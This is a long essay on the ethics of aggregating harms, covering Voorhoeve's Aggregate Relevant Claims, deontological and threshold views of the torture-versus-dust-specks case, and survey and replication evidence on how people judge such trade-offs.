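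Another awkward result of comparing complaints in pairs is that we would have to save one person from death rather than any number of people from paralysis, because death is the greater loss. Scanlon suggested in 1998 that we may consider how many people are affected when the lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one. That would avoid the result, but it is hard to explain why numbers should ever count if only individual complaints matter.

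### Aggregate Relevant Claims

Alex Voorhoeve developed Scanlon's suggestion into a definite rule, Aggregate Relevant Claims (ARC), which is now the standard example of partial aggregation. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends the rule against objections, and Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, applies it to public health. It has five clauses:

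1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete when we can't satisfy them together.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off they would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.
5. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

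Suppose a claim to be saved from death has a strength of 1,000, a claim to avoid paraplegia 100, and a claim to avoid a mild migraine 0.001. Suppose also that a claim is relevant if it is at least a twentieth as strong as the strongest competing claim. Paraplegia is then relevant to death, and saving eleven people from paraplegia takes priority over saving one life. Migraines are not relevant to death. Without the fourth clause, just over a million migraines would outweigh a life, but under ARC no number can. Kneer and Viehoff stress in *Partial Aggregation* that the migraine still has some importance and stops counting only because it is competing with something so much more serious.

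Voorhoeve draws the line between paraplegia and migraines by asking when a person may put their own claim first. If you were about to become paraplegic and had just enough money either to prevent it or to cure a dying stranger, you could permissibly help yourself, though saving the stranger would be admirable. But you couldn't permissibly let the stranger die to spare yourself a headache. On this account, a claim is relevant when the person who has it could permissibly put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. Specks are therefore clearly irrelevant to torture, since nobody may leave a stranger to fifty years of torture to keep a speck out of their own eye.

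John Halstead objects that one could always modify two conflicting approaches until they gave the desired answers, and that ARC looks like such a modification. Voorhoeve answers that we have reason to follow both approaches. One adds up everybody's losses because everybody matters equally, and the other compares people one by one because each has a separate life. The test of what people may keep for themselves marks where adding is most objectionable on the second approach. This answers the charge that the boundary is arbitrary. It is less clear why limits on selfishness should govern a choice by someone with nothing at stake.

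ARC also seems to condemn ordinary health services, which treat minor ailments while some patients with fatal diseases go without care. Voorhoeve replies that an untreated cold occasionally turns into a dangerous lung infection, and such serious complications are relevant claims. He adds that people may pay more towards a service that also treats their minor complaints, so the minor treatments bring in their own money. Where minor and life-saving treatments compete for the same money, ARC requires funding the life-saving ones.

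### Tomlin's objection from added claims

ARC is easy to apply when everyone on the same side faces the same harm. In *On Limited Aggregation*, Tomlin (2017) asks what happens when people on the same side face different harms. He assumes that severe impairment is relevant to death, and that mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment but not to death. He also assumes that ten severe impairments outweigh one death, and that ten mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment. ARC's fourth clause can then mean different things, depending on which claim we use for comparison.

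| How a claim becomes relevant | Group A | Group B | First verdict | People added | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is strong enough compared with the strongest claim in the other group | 1 death | 10 severe impairments | Save B | 1 mild impairment to A, 1 billion to B | Save A |
| It is strong enough compared with the strongest claim in either group | 100 mild impairments | 10 severe impairments | Save A | 1 death to A | Save B |
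| It passes the test in the first row, or is at least as strong as a claim that does | 1 death | Very many mild impairments | Save A | 1 mild impairment to A | Save B |

In the first row, the mild impairment added to A counts because it competes with severe impairments, while the billion added to B don't count because they compete with a death. Identical claims are therefore treated differently depending on which claims they compete with. If the first verdict was close, the single mild impairment in A can reverse it.

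Tomlin illustrates the second row with a lifeboat crew whose ethics adviser tells them by radio to head for A. They discover that A also includes a dying person, who has the strongest claim of anybody, and press on with more enthusiasm. The adviser then tells them to turn round and go to B instead, because the death makes A's hundred mild impairments irrelevant, and B's ten severe impairments outweigh a single death.

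The rule in the third row avoids both results, but under it, adding one mild impairment to A makes all of B's mild impairments relevant. If there are enough of them, they outweigh the dying person's claim, which is what ARC was supposed to prevent. Tomlin fears that no comparison rule can treat equal claims equally and also guarantee that adding a claim to a group never counts against it.

According to *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, the biggest problem for these views is a related dilemma that Joe Horton posed in 2018. One side of the dilemma is that a winning group can lose after gaining more claims, even though the other group has gained only weaker or fewer ones.

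### Local and global relevance

Victor Tadros replied with a local version of irrelevance, on which a claim too weak to count against a much stronger claim can still offset other claims. On a global version, an irrelevant claim drops out of the whole decision. Van Gils and Tomlin later turned the local version into a procedure called sequential claims-matching. We start with the strongest claims and cancel them against relevant claims on the other side, then do the same with the strongest remaining claims until only one side has any left.

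This gives better answers in Tomlin's cases. In the first, A's death cancels nearly all of B's severe impairments, and B's billion mild impairments easily outweigh A's single mild impairment. In the lifeboat case, the dying person again cancels nearly all the severe impairments, so the hundred mild ones in A determine the choice and the crew keep going. In the third, nothing in B is relevant to the death, so A is still the better choice.

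A case from the philosopher Frances Kamm shows a problem with the local version. You have enough medicine to save only one of two dying people. If you save the second, there will be a little left over to cure someone else's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat is too trivial to affect who lives. But under local relevance the two deaths cancel out, so the sore throat decides whom you should save. Similarly, if you could save only one of two people from fifty years of torture, a speck in a third person's eye could decide which one you should save. The global version can ignore the speck, but Tomlin's lifeboat is a problem for it.

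Someone could reasonably accept a speck as a tie-breaker, because the two torture victims have equal claims and the third person has something at stake. That seems a smaller concession than turning the lifeboat round.

### Doing harm and using people

ARC concerns whom to help. Deontologists are more concerned with what we may do to one person to help others, and they usually appeal to two distinctions. *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, by Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, explains both in terms of rights.

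Under the doctrine of doing and allowing, harming someone is harder to justify than letting harm happen to them. We have a right that others not harm us in certain ways, but no equally general right to their help. You may drive past one drowning person to reach five others in time, but you may not run over someone trapped on the road to do so.

The doctrine of double effect makes harm we intend harder to justify than harm we merely foresee. One explanation is that people have a special right not to be used without their consent. A surgeon who kills a healthy patient and transplants his organs into five others uses him to save them, whereas a surgeon who gives a scarce drug to five patients rather than to a sixth only foresees that the sixth will die.

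Deontologists disagree about the second distinction. Scanlon doesn't think an agent's intentions directly affect whether an act is permissible. He discusses Judith Thomson's example of a runaway trolley on a track that loops back towards five people. You can send it the other way round the loop, where it will hit one person and stop. The five survive only because the trolley hits the one, yet many people think you may divert it.

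Suppose a machine will put specks in everyone's eyes unless we give it somebody to torture. Handing over a victim would break both constraints, because we would be harming that person as a means of stopping the specks. Now suppose we could instead deflect a device that was about to produce the specks, but it would then terribly injure one bystander. We would still be doing harm by deflecting it, but we wouldn't need the bystander's suffering to achieve our aim. A deontologist could consider this less objectionable than handing over the victim, even if the two injuries were equally bad.

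### Threshold deontology

An absolute deontologist accepts no exceptions to a constraint, so they think it would be wrong to kill one innocent person even to save a large city. Many deontologists find this too rigid and accept threshold deontology, which lets us violate a constraint once enough is at stake. Most of its defenders reserve the exception for catastrophes, but the theory itself doesn't set a particular threshold.

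It also doesn't specify what the threshold measures. One possibility is the difference between the number of people we save and the number we kill. If this difference must be at least a thousand, we may not kill one person to save two, but we may kill a thousand to save two thousand, although that amounts to the same trade a thousand times over. Nelkin and colleagues suggest that a ratio makes more sense, because the ratio of people killed to people saved is one to two in both cases.

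A ratio of people isn't enough for the specks case, because 3^^^3 beneficiaries to one victim would exceed any ordinary ratio. The threshold also has to account for how much each person stands to lose. If each speck adds a fixed amount toward the threshold, 3^^^3 of them will exceed any ordinary finite threshold, and the threshold deontologist will have to permit the torture. There will also be some number of specks at which preventing just one more makes the torture permissible.

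A threshold deontologist who rejects the torture however many specks it would prevent has to say that specks never count towards an exception to the ban on torture. This is a limit on aggregation, much like ARC's, and it doesn't follow from the ban alone.

### Three versions of the choice

Whether a theory favours the specks can depend on how the choice comes about. Consider three versions:

- **Inflict:** You must either torture one person for fifty years or put a speck in the eye of each of 3^^^3 people.
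- **Prevent:** One person is about to suffer agony equivalent to the torture, and 3^^^3 people are about to get specks, all from natural causes. You can prevent the agony or the specks, but not both.
- **Five tortures:** Other people are about to torture five victims for fifty years each. You can stop them only by torturing a sixth person for fifty years.

| Theory | Inflict | Prevent | Five tortures |
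|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Torture | Prevent the specks | Torture the one |
| Consequentialism with lexical priority for torture | Specks | Prevent the agony | Torture the one |
| Partial aggregation | Specks, if it applies to harms we inflict | Prevent the agony | Open |
| Absolute deontology | Specks, if the absolute ban covers torture but not specks | Open | Refuse |
| Threshold deontology | Open: depends on whether specks count towards the threshold | Open | Open, but refuse if only a catastrophe is enough |

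The utilitarian row assumes that the torture has no further effects on anyone. The consequentialist in the second row is trying to minimise torture and treats equivalent natural agony as equally bad, so they will commit one torture to prevent five. They agree with the absolute deontologist about Inflict but disagree completely about Five tortures.

Partial aggregation does not settle Five tortures, because it is a view about how to weigh claims and can be held with or without a constraint against torture. ARC's arithmetic favours the five, but Voorhoeve applies ARC to public decisions about relieving naturally occurring harms, not to torturing one person for the benefit of others.

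In the absolute deontologist's row, Prevent is open because letting either harm happen doesn't break the ban on torturing. Tomlin points out that one can add up all harms when deciding whom to save and still accept rights, constraints and the distinction between doing and allowing. Such a deontologist would prevent the specks rather than one person's agony, but would refuse to torture anybody. Conversely, Larry Temkin's limits on aggregation concern which outcomes are better, so a consequentialist could adopt them.

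Choosing the specks therefore doesn't show that someone is a deontologist. Even answers to all three questions might not show this, since a consequentialist can also rank outcomes differently for each agent, as in the earlier discussion of consequentialising. A view about whom to help also doesn't settle Yudkowsky's original question about which event you would prefer. A follower of Voorhoeve could say that the specks are the worse outcome but that we should still prevent the torture.

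### What consistency costs

CEV acts only on wishes that don't contradict themselves. A consequentialist who gives lexical priority to preventing torture can meet this condition, because a lexical ranking puts every outcome in a single order. But under this ranking, the slightest risk of torture outweighs any number of lesser harms.

An absolute ban on torture is also consistent, provided that people always have a permitted option, which they usually do because they can refrain from torturing. But if the ban covered every harm, both options in Inflict would be wrong, and the theory would need another rule to choose between them. An absolute ban on torture also needs a rule for acts that might lead to torture. Banning even the smallest risk has the same drawback as lexical priority, while banning only acts that are certain to lead to torture would permit a 99% risk. Nelkin and colleagues describe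 how to treat risk as an unsettled question for deontologists of both kinds.

Another difficulty for partial aggregation is that the choice between two options can depend on whether a third is available, even if the third isn't chosen. In Voorhoeve's example, a thousand cases of paraplegia outweigh one death, and a billion severed fingers outweigh a thousand cases of paraplegia. A severed finger is relevant to paraplegia but not to death. If we can either prevent the paraplegia or save the fingers, then under ARC, we should save the fingers. If saving the dying person is a third option, we should prevent the paraplegia instead.

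Voorhoeve finds the same pattern in ordinary promises. In his example, you would rather live alone than put up an asylum seeker for a few months, and this is permissible. Then an acquaintance asks to stay, as you once promised he could. You may not refuse him merely to protect your privacy, but you may give the room to the asylum seeker instead. The acquaintance's request therefore rules out living alone, even if he never gets the room.

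Tomlin adds that utilitarians can make similar choices. Suppose you must give a prize to one of three candidates. Considering only other people's happiness, A is the best choice, B is second and C is third. But C would be so miserable about losing to A in particular that choosing C is better when they are the only two candidates. A utilitarian would then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. These choices are consistent because "choosing A" has different effects when C is the loser. Defenders of ARC can similarly say that "saving the fingers" is a different act when it means leaving somebody to die.

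This reply protects ARC from contradicting itself, but it requires ARC's supporters to remember the options they have passed up. If they considered each exchange alone, they would switch from saving the life to preventing the paraplegia, then to saving the fingers, and then back to saving the life, like the person who pays a penny for each exchange. If they remember that they could have saved the life, they will stop at preventing the paraplegia.

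Extrapolated people might accept this, or they might conclude that the extra complications aren't worth it. Philosophers who have worked through the problem disagree with one another. Van Gils thinks relevance views work only when there are at most two competing groups. He advises contractualists to prefer a theory that applies more widely, even though it doesn't limit aggregation and can't justify Scanlon's verdict about Jones. Kirsten Mann (2026) defends the relevance view in a doctoral thesis and develops new versions of it to avoid ARC's problems and cover more than the simple cases.

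## What people judge before any idealisation

An extrapolation has to start with people as they are now, and their present judgements are the easiest part to measure. Most of the relevant surveys are about medical treatment rather than torture. Respondents usually choose whether a hospital or health service should save a few people from death or cure a much larger number of something minor. Under full aggregation, curing enough minor ailments takes priority over saving the lives.

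### Cysts against appendicitis

Kneer and Viehoff ran three experiments to find out whether ordinary people aggregate partially. For the first, they recruited 127 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 77 who passed their attention and comprehension checks. These participants read about four conditions:

- acute appendicitis, which kills within hours or days without treatment
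- a meningioma, here a non-cancerous growth in the lining of the brain that causes constant and often severe headaches
- knee damage that rules out sport and causes about an hour of distracting pain a day
- a ganglion cyst, a pea-sized bump on the hand that hurts mildly about once a month

Participants considered a doctor who can afford one new operating room. Each quarter, the room can treat either ten patients with a worse condition or a larger number with a milder one. Participants could say how many milder cases would justify choosing them, or that no number would. The table gives the percentage who said no number would.

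| Ten patients with | Against meningiomas | Against knee damage | Against cysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 68% | 82% | 94% |
| Meningioma | – | 56% | 82% |
| Knee damage | – | – | 86% |

58% of participants refused to trade in some of the six comparisons but not in others, as partial aggregation predicts. Another 39% refused in all six. Only 3%, or about two people, named a number every time, as full aggregation requires.

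The 39% may not all hold the extreme view their answers imply. Taken literally, their answers mean that they would leave any number of people with constant headaches to save ten lives, and any number with bad knees to cure ten people's headaches. Some may have disliked the question and answered "no number" to avoid thinking of one. Within each row, refusals become more common as the milder condition gets milder, and this pattern is more informative.

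These answers also bear on the spectrum argument, which relies on people accepting every step from the worst harm to the mildest. Here 86% refused the step from knee damage to cysts, so at most 14% can have accepted every step from appendicitis down to cysts. Everyone else can reject the overall trade without denying transitivity. But these steps are much bigger than the ones in the spectrum argument. Someone who refuses to go from knee damage to cysts in one step might still accept each of a hundred smaller steps between them.

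### Nails, paraplegia and death

Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) surveyed a larger sample, chosen to be roughly representative of the UK population. They started with 446 responses and excluded 57, nearly all from people who didn't rank the three conditions in the intended order of severity. The conditions were a nail disease that causes minor discomfort, paraplegia, and a fatal autoimmune disorder.

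Participants advised the director of a health system who could fund only one of two programmes. They first said which to fund if each would cure 100 people. Those who chose the programme for the fatal disorder then said how many people the other would have to cure for the two to be equally good. They could also answer that such a number existed but they didn't know it, or that no number was large enough.

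When the alternative was curing the nail disease, 71% said that no number was large enough, but only 13% said so when it was curing paraplegia. That 13% is much lower than the 68% who thought that no number of meningiomas could outweigh ten cases of appendicitis. This may be partly because participants in the British survey could accept a trade without naming a number.

Luptakova and Voorhoeve then compared each person's pair of answers with several theories:

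- 33% fitted limited aggregation, on which enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh saving lives but nail disease never can.
- 12% fitted full aggregation.
- 12% fitted a rule that always favours the worst off.
- 44% fitted none of these.

Most in the last group gave equal priority to curing 100 people of paraplegia and saving 100 from death, even though they had rated death as clearly worse. Some may have been protesting the choice, or may have thought that everyone who needs treatment has an equal right to it. Another possible explanation is the philosopher John Taurek's 1977 argument that a bystander may adopt the point of view of anyone affected. So if you could permissibly save yourself from paraplegia rather than save a stranger's life, a bystander could permissibly make the same choice for you. Luptakova and Voorhoeve write that this view could explain the answers of about a quarter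 of their respondents.

The 71% figure is more relevant to the specks case than the 33% figure. Someone who treats paraplegia and death alike fits none of the theories, but can still believe that no number of sore nails could outweigh a life.

The survey also tested whether people were defending whatever they thought the health system already did. Some participants were told that only treatment for the fatal disorder was currently covered. They were slightly more likely to refuse to trade, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for characteristics such as age and health. So this bias probably doesn't explain much of the result. But the survey took about six minutes and involved no discussion, so it mostly recorded first reactions.

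### How the question changes the answer

Earlier health surveys found much less resistance to aggregation, partly because they asked different questions. In 1996, Peter Ubel and colleagues asked 42 university students how many people they would have to cure of a minor illness to equal the *benefit* of saving ten people from appendicitis. Of the students, 40.5% said no number would be enough for cysts, and 4.8% said so for meningiomas. If everyone who said this about meningiomas also said it about cysts, 35.7% of the students aggregated partially, accepting a trade-off for meningiomas but not for cysts.

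Kneer and Viehoff adapted their illnesses from this study but asked what the doctor *should choose*. Refusals rose to 94% for cysts and 68% for meningiomas. The two samples were small and recruited differently, so wording may not explain the whole gap, but there is good reason to expect it to matter. Someone who believes that curing a billion cysts would do more total good than saving ten lives could still think it wrong to let ten people die for that, and a question about benefits would not detect this objection.

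Luptakova and Voorhoeve therefore recommend asking about choices, which makes sense for health policy. But Yudkowsky asked which of two events you would prefer to happen, which is closer to asking which is worse. On the benefit question, about 60% of Ubel's students thought some number of cysts would be enough. The 94% is better evidence that people think it wrong to sacrifice lives for minor cures than that they think no number of minor ailments could be worse than ten deaths.

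A third way to word the question is to ask which policy people would *prefer*. In 1998, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Ángel López-Nicolás asked 83 Spanish students to choose between saving ten newborns and treating a "very large number" of other people, such as 100,000. Most chose the newborns when the other patients had moderate pain, but most chose the other patients when their condition was serious enough. However, preferences can reflect self-interest as well as morality, and some students who chose the newborns might have switched if the number had been larger. The choice also involved newborns, whose deaths some people regard as less bad than those of older children or adults.

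Laura Damschroder and colleagues (2007) surveyed more than 800 Americans. Forty per cent would always cure ten people of quadriplegia rather than up to a million people of paralysis in one foot, but only 7% would do so when the alternative was curing up to a million people of paraplegia. Of those who refused to trade at a million, 59% said that no number of people in the world would change their answer. If this percentage applies equally to both comparisons, about a fifth of the sample (59% of the 33-point difference) aggregated partially, meaning that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh ten of quadriplegia for them, but no number of paralysed feet could. That is probably an underestimate, because a paralysed foot is a serious harm, and people who refuse to add up only trivial harms are not counted.

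The same researchers also tested the effect of wording directly, by asking about equally large groups of patients with conditions of different severity. The share of people who treated the two groups as equal depended heavily on how they asked:

| Question or role | Treated both groups as equal |
|---|---|
| Which group benefits more? | 43% |
| Evaluating the choice from a distance | 32% |
| Making the decision yourself | 21% |
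| Deciding after a reminder that the other group will go untreated | 12% |

The benefits of treatment didn't change between these versions. Extrapolated people would presumably notice if their answers depended on the wording, but they would still have to decide which version was the right question to ask.

A study of income had broadly similar results to the health surveys. Frank Cowell, Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden (2015) asked 642 British and Norwegian students whether a large enough gain for one poor person could justify taking £1 from every rich person, no matter how many there were. A third said yes but also rejected the rule that the worst off always come first. But a rich person may not notice the loss of £1, so some of these students might have thought there was no harm to add up.

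### Small harms as tie-breakers

Kamm's sore-throat case divided supporters of partial aggregation over whether a trivial harm can break a tie between two deaths. It can on the local version of irrelevance, but not on the global one.

Kneer and Viehoff tested a similar case on 109 people. A cobra has bitten both Ms Smith and Ms Jones, and Sally has only one dose of antidote. If she goes to help Ms Jones, she can also cure Mr Jones's mild headache with an aspirin. His headache would otherwise last half an hour. Fifty-five per cent said Sally should flip a coin to decide which woman to save. In another version, Mr Jones is about to develop a chronic condition that would give him a mild headache every week. Only 22% wanted a coin flip in that version, while 67% wanted Sally to save Ms Jones and treat her husband.

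*Fair Chances vs. Better Outcomes in Complex Moral Trade-Offs*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports a repeat of this experiment with 309 people. 65% chose the coin flip for the single headache, and 37% chose it for the chronic condition. It made no significant difference whether participants imagined making the decision themselves or judged what someone else should do.

These results fit the global version better, but they don't show that people give the headache no weight. Someone could want to cure it and still care more about giving both women an equal chance. A utilitarian would save Ms Jones, because a lottery adds nothing to anyone's welfare unless people care whether the procedure is fair.

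Another experiment in the abstract, with 323 people, is even harder to reconcile with utilitarianism. An emergency worker has one ambulance and two accidents. Without prompt treatment, the driver in each accident will become paraplegic, and at one accident someone will also lose a finger. When a second person would lose the finger, about 60% of participants sent the ambulance to that accident and about a third flipped a coin. When the driver would lose it, nearly everyone sent the ambulance there. The total injuries were the same in both versions, but people gave the finger more weight when the same person faced both harms, as we would expect if they add up harms more readily within one life than across several.

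People also let things other than harm break a tie. In a further study of 207 people, participants could shoot a drone down onto either of two buildings, and it would kill five civilians either way. When one building had a beautiful garden, 46% picked a building instead of flipping a coin, and when one was a landmark, 82% did. Over 91% still said that the two groups of civilians had equally strong claims. So people can choose the better outcome in a case like this without thinking that anyone's claim is weaker.

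### Fingers and burning buildings

Voorhoeve explains partial aggregation by linking the harms we may add up to the harms we may refuse to accept for a stranger's sake. Kneer and Viehoff tested whether people's judgements show this link. They asked 138 people whether a hospital near a sawmill should use extra money to treat many severed fingers or to save one patient with a fatal head injury every quarter. Two-thirds said no number of fingers could justify letting the patient die.

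The participants then imagined that they were the only person who could rescue someone from a burning building, and picked the most serious injury they would be morally required to accept. On Voorhoeve's account, if no number of fingers can outweigh a life, you should be willing to lose your own finger to save someone's life. But 41% of the people who had said that no number of fingers can outweigh a life thought they weren't required to give up even one, while 24% thought they had to accept anything short of death.

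Kneer and Viehoff conclude that their data don't clearly support Voorhoeve's explanation. The results do slightly favour it, though. Among people who had been willing to add up fingers, 60% said they weren't required to lose one, and the difference from 41% was statistically significant. The overall correlation between the two sets of answers was only 0.16 and narrowly missed significance.

Voorhoeve was describing what morality requires rather than how people think, so this experiment can't refute him. But it suggests that many people have never connected the two questions. If they saw a connection, they could make their answers consistent either by letting enough fingers outweigh a life or by accepting a greater duty to strangers.

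### Torture and specks on LessWrong

In the health surveys, Dr Smith and Sally only decide whom to help, whereas in the Inflict version of the specks case, somebody has to carry out the torture. A person might think that curing enough cysts outweighs preventing a death but still refuse to torture anybody, so the surveys could underestimate how many people would refuse in Inflict. The surveys also compare minor harms with death and disability, and people may not weigh fifty years of torture in the same way.

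LessWrong's 2012 survey of its readers asked about the specks case. Of nearly 1,200 respondents, 435 chose the specks, 261 chose the torture and 225 weren't sure. Most of the others skipped the question. Among those who took a side, about five in eight preferred the specks.

One reader later broke down the answers by moral theory, using a copy of the data with slightly fewer responses. One of the options was virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character traits it expresses.

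| Moral view | Number of people | Chose the specks |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | 560 | 41% |
| Deontology | 36 | 67% |
| Virtue ethics | 116 | 65% |
| Other or none | 145 | 47% |

The remaining 59% of consequentialists included some who were unsure as well as those who chose the torture. But another analysis of the survey, *LessWrong survey results*, found that consequentialists were far more likely to choose it than deontologists or virtue ethicists.

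The link is far from perfect. Consequentialists were so numerous on LessWrong that they made up about 230 of the roughly 400 people in the table who chose the specks, the supposedly deontological answer. These consequentialists may rank outcomes in some way other than by adding up harms, or they may not have applied their theory to this case.

We can't treat these figures as an estimate of what the public thinks. The respondents were volunteers on a site that Yudkowsky founded, and a quarter of them said they had read nearly all of his main series of essays. About 89% were men. Only 4% were deontologists, so the 67% is based on 36 people. A commenter on *LessWrong survey results* also found that consequentialists had closer ties to the site; for example, they had read more of those essays. Reading Yudkowsky may have made people more likely to call themselves consequentialists and to choose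 the torture. But the torture answer still came second, even though these readers were unusually likely to have seen the case for it.

### Professional philosophers

Philosophers have at least spent longer thinking about moral theories than most people. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives the answers of 1,785 of them to the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. On normative ethics, 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32% towards deontology and 31% towards consequentialism, though respondents could endorse more than one answer. 25% endorsed only virtue ethics, 20% only deontology and 21% only consequentialism. The share of utilitarians is presumably smaller than the share of consequentialists, since utilitarianism is one form of consequentialism.

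Two of the survey's main questions were about trolley cases, and none was about adding up small harms. In the first trolley case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you switch it to a side track, where it will kill one. Sixty-three per cent of philosophers said you ought to switch it, and 13% said you ought not to. In the second, you can save the five only by pushing a man off a footbridge. Here 22% said to push him and 56% said not to.

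The number of deaths is the same in both cases, so most philosophers who would switch the trolley but not push the man must think something besides the death toll matters. Some of them are consequentialists. About 530 respondents accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, but only about 380 said to push. Even if all 380 and all 45 people who gave no usable answer to the footbridge question were consequentialists, at least a hundred consequentialists answered it without endorsing the push. Some of them had also endorsed another theory, and others may have been undecided about the case.

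Someone's refusal to push one man to save five doesn't show whether they would permit torturing one person to spare 3^^^3 people a dust speck in the eye. A threshold deontologist could refuse the push and still permit the torture.

About a quarter of philosophers chose neither answer even in the easier switch case. According to PhilPeople, 8% were undecided, 6% thought there was no fact of the matter and 5% found the question too unclear to answer. The rest gave other answers, such as a combination of views.

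The survey also asked a smaller group whether morality depends on general principles; 55% leaned towards yes and 34% towards particularism, the view that it doesn't. If the particularists are right, idealised people could agree about the torture and many other cases without agreeing on any theory that explains their verdicts.

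## What reflection does to moral judgements

Most people initially refuse to add up small harms in surveys, but CEV would act on what they would want after far more thought. Nobody has observed that much reflection. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which psychologists get people to think longer or take an unfamiliar point of view, then see whether their verdicts change. Nearly all of these are about killing one person to save several, so they bear on the specks case only indirectly.

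### Greene's dual-process theory

Much of this research tests a theory developed by Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher at Harvard. In 2001 he and his colleagues scanned the brains of people considering cases such as the footbridge. Greene came to think that quick, effortless and unconscious thinking typically leads people to deontological moral judgements, while slow, deliberate thinking typically leads them to consequentialist ones. On his account, the thought of pushing a man to his death sets off a strong emotional reaction that few people overcome by reasoning. The thought of flipping a switch sets off a weak reaction or none, so more people count the lives and divert the trolley.

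If Greene is right, people should give more consequentialist verdicts when encouraged to think, and fewer when hurried or distracted. "Consequentialist" here describes only the verdict, not the person's reasons for it. People with psychopathic traits, for example, are unusually willing to sacrifice one person to save others. The psychologist Paul Conway, in *What Do Moral Dilemmas Tell Us?*, attributes this to indifference to the victim rather than concern for the total outcome, which they also care about less than other people do.

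Research by Nelkin and colleagues suggests a different explanation of ordinary judgements. Most of their participants were confident that someone should not kill 99 people to save 100, but should kill one to save 100. They were about evenly split on killing one to save two. This looks like threshold deontology with a low threshold. Nelkin and colleagues think it would be odd if people switched from one mental system to another as the trade-off became more favourable. They tentatively suggest that people weigh the prohibition on killing and the consequences in a single calculation.

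### The debunking argument

Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer have used the theory to defend utilitarianism. They offer a debunking argument, which discredits a belief by explaining where it came from. For the footbridge case, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People refuse to push the man because of an automatic alarm at close-up physical violence.
2. Humans have this alarm because their ancestors lived in small groups, where all violence was close up.
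3. Whether you kill someone with your hands or with a switch makes no moral difference.
4. So the refusal responds to something irrelevant, and people who understood this would stop trusting it.
5. The judgement that five deaths are worse than one has no such origin, so it would survive.

This argument applies well to extrapolation, because CEV's idealised people would have full self-knowledge. They would learn the causes of their intuitions, much as the person who wants green shoes outlawed would learn about their own bitterness.

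The philosopher Selim Berker objected in 2009 that the argument depends mainly on its third premise, which is a moral judgement that brain scans cannot support. Someone who refuses to push might say that the wrong lies in using the man to stop the trolley, whether or not anyone touches him. Learning about the alarm would not show that this person was wrong.

Guy Kahane, in his commentary on Conway, argues that if people who endorse the sacrifice are thinking harder, they may simply be overcoming a strong intuition, which doesn't show that they should. Someone might need just as much effort to suppress the urge to help and walk away from a train wreck.

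The argument also applies to only part of the specks case. Alarm at violence might explain why people refuse to torture someone themselves, but the doctor in the health surveys attacks nobody, and nearly everyone still prioritises treating appendicitis over treating any number of cysts. To debunk that judgement, a utilitarian needs to explain it by a different cause, such as our poor grasp of large numbers.

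Utilitarian intuitions have causes too. Natural selection would have favoured creatures that hated pain whether or not pain is really bad, so the belief that pain is bad seems as open to debunking as the alarm at violence. Without that belief, a utilitarian has no reason to give weight to either the torture or the specks. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer replied in 2012 that impartial concern for everyone more likely comes from reason, because evolution should have favoured concern for ourselves, our relatives and our allies. But impartiality only requires us to count everyone equally. As Kahane has pointed out, we still need a view of what is good or bad for people, and the obvious candidates have evolutionary explanations.

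Impartiality also does not require us to add up different people's harms. One could explain this adding as a habit carried over from handling money or planning a single life, where a loss today can bring a gain tomorrow. This explanation is speculative, but so are many explanations of deontological intuitions.

An extrapolated person could respond to all this by distrusting every intuition with unflattering origins, which might leave them with no moral theory. Or they could keep the intuitions they still endorse after learning their origins, which a deontologist could do as easily as a utilitarian.

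### Puzzles before dilemmas

The most direct experimental support for Greene's theory came from Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Greene, in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (2012). They used the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but ten comes to mind first.

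The experimenters randomly assigned people to do the puzzles before or after judging three dilemmas, including the footbridge. They reasoned that catching yourself in a wrong answer puts you in a reflective mood. People who did the puzzles first rated the sacrifices about half a point more acceptable on a seven-point scale.

Later researchers have had trouble getting the same result. *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)* (Pereira, 2024) describes attempts by Attie and Knobe in 2017 and by Fereday in 2019, then reports a new one using puzzles that fewer people would have seen before.

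| Experiment | People | Average rating, puzzles first | Average rating, dilemmas first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paxton, Ungar and Greene | 92 | 3.77 | 3.25 |
| Attie and Knobe | 298 | 3.19 | 2.99 |
| Fereday | 82 | 3.54 | 3.66 |
| Pereira | 160 | 2.74 | 2.96 |

None of the three later differences was statistically significant, and two were in the opposite direction to the first. If we weight all four by sample size, doing the puzzles first raises the rating by about a tenth of a point. Paxton and other colleagues found a large effect in 2014, but with only 17 people and one dilemma.

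Pereira's study was a student project, so it deserves less weight than a peer-reviewed one, but Pereira found two other correlations. People who took longer over the survey were slightly less favourable to the sacrifices. People who already knew the dilemmas were more favourable, with a correlation of 0.30. That could mean that thinking about these cases for years makes people more utilitarian, or that people who read about trolley problems were more utilitarian to begin with.

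### Time pressure and distraction

Researchers have also tested the theory by limiting thinking time. Renata Suter and Ralph Hertwig reported in 2011 that people who had to answer quickly gave more deontological verdicts, but only in dilemmas where saving the many meant severely harming an innocent person. A much larger experiment, *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, found no such effect. The 543 people under time pressure gave utilitarian answers 48.6% of the time, compared with 45.3% for the 559 who had to wait. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction to Greene's prediction.

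Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) tracked how individual people's answers changed with reflection. In four studies, participants first answered each dilemma quickly while remembering a pattern of dots, then reconsidered for as long as they liked. In more than 70% of the cases where the final answer was utilitarian, the first answer had been too. So people often don't need to reason their way to the utilitarian verdict. This weakens the debunking argument, which relies on a contrast between deontological reflex and utilitarian calculation.

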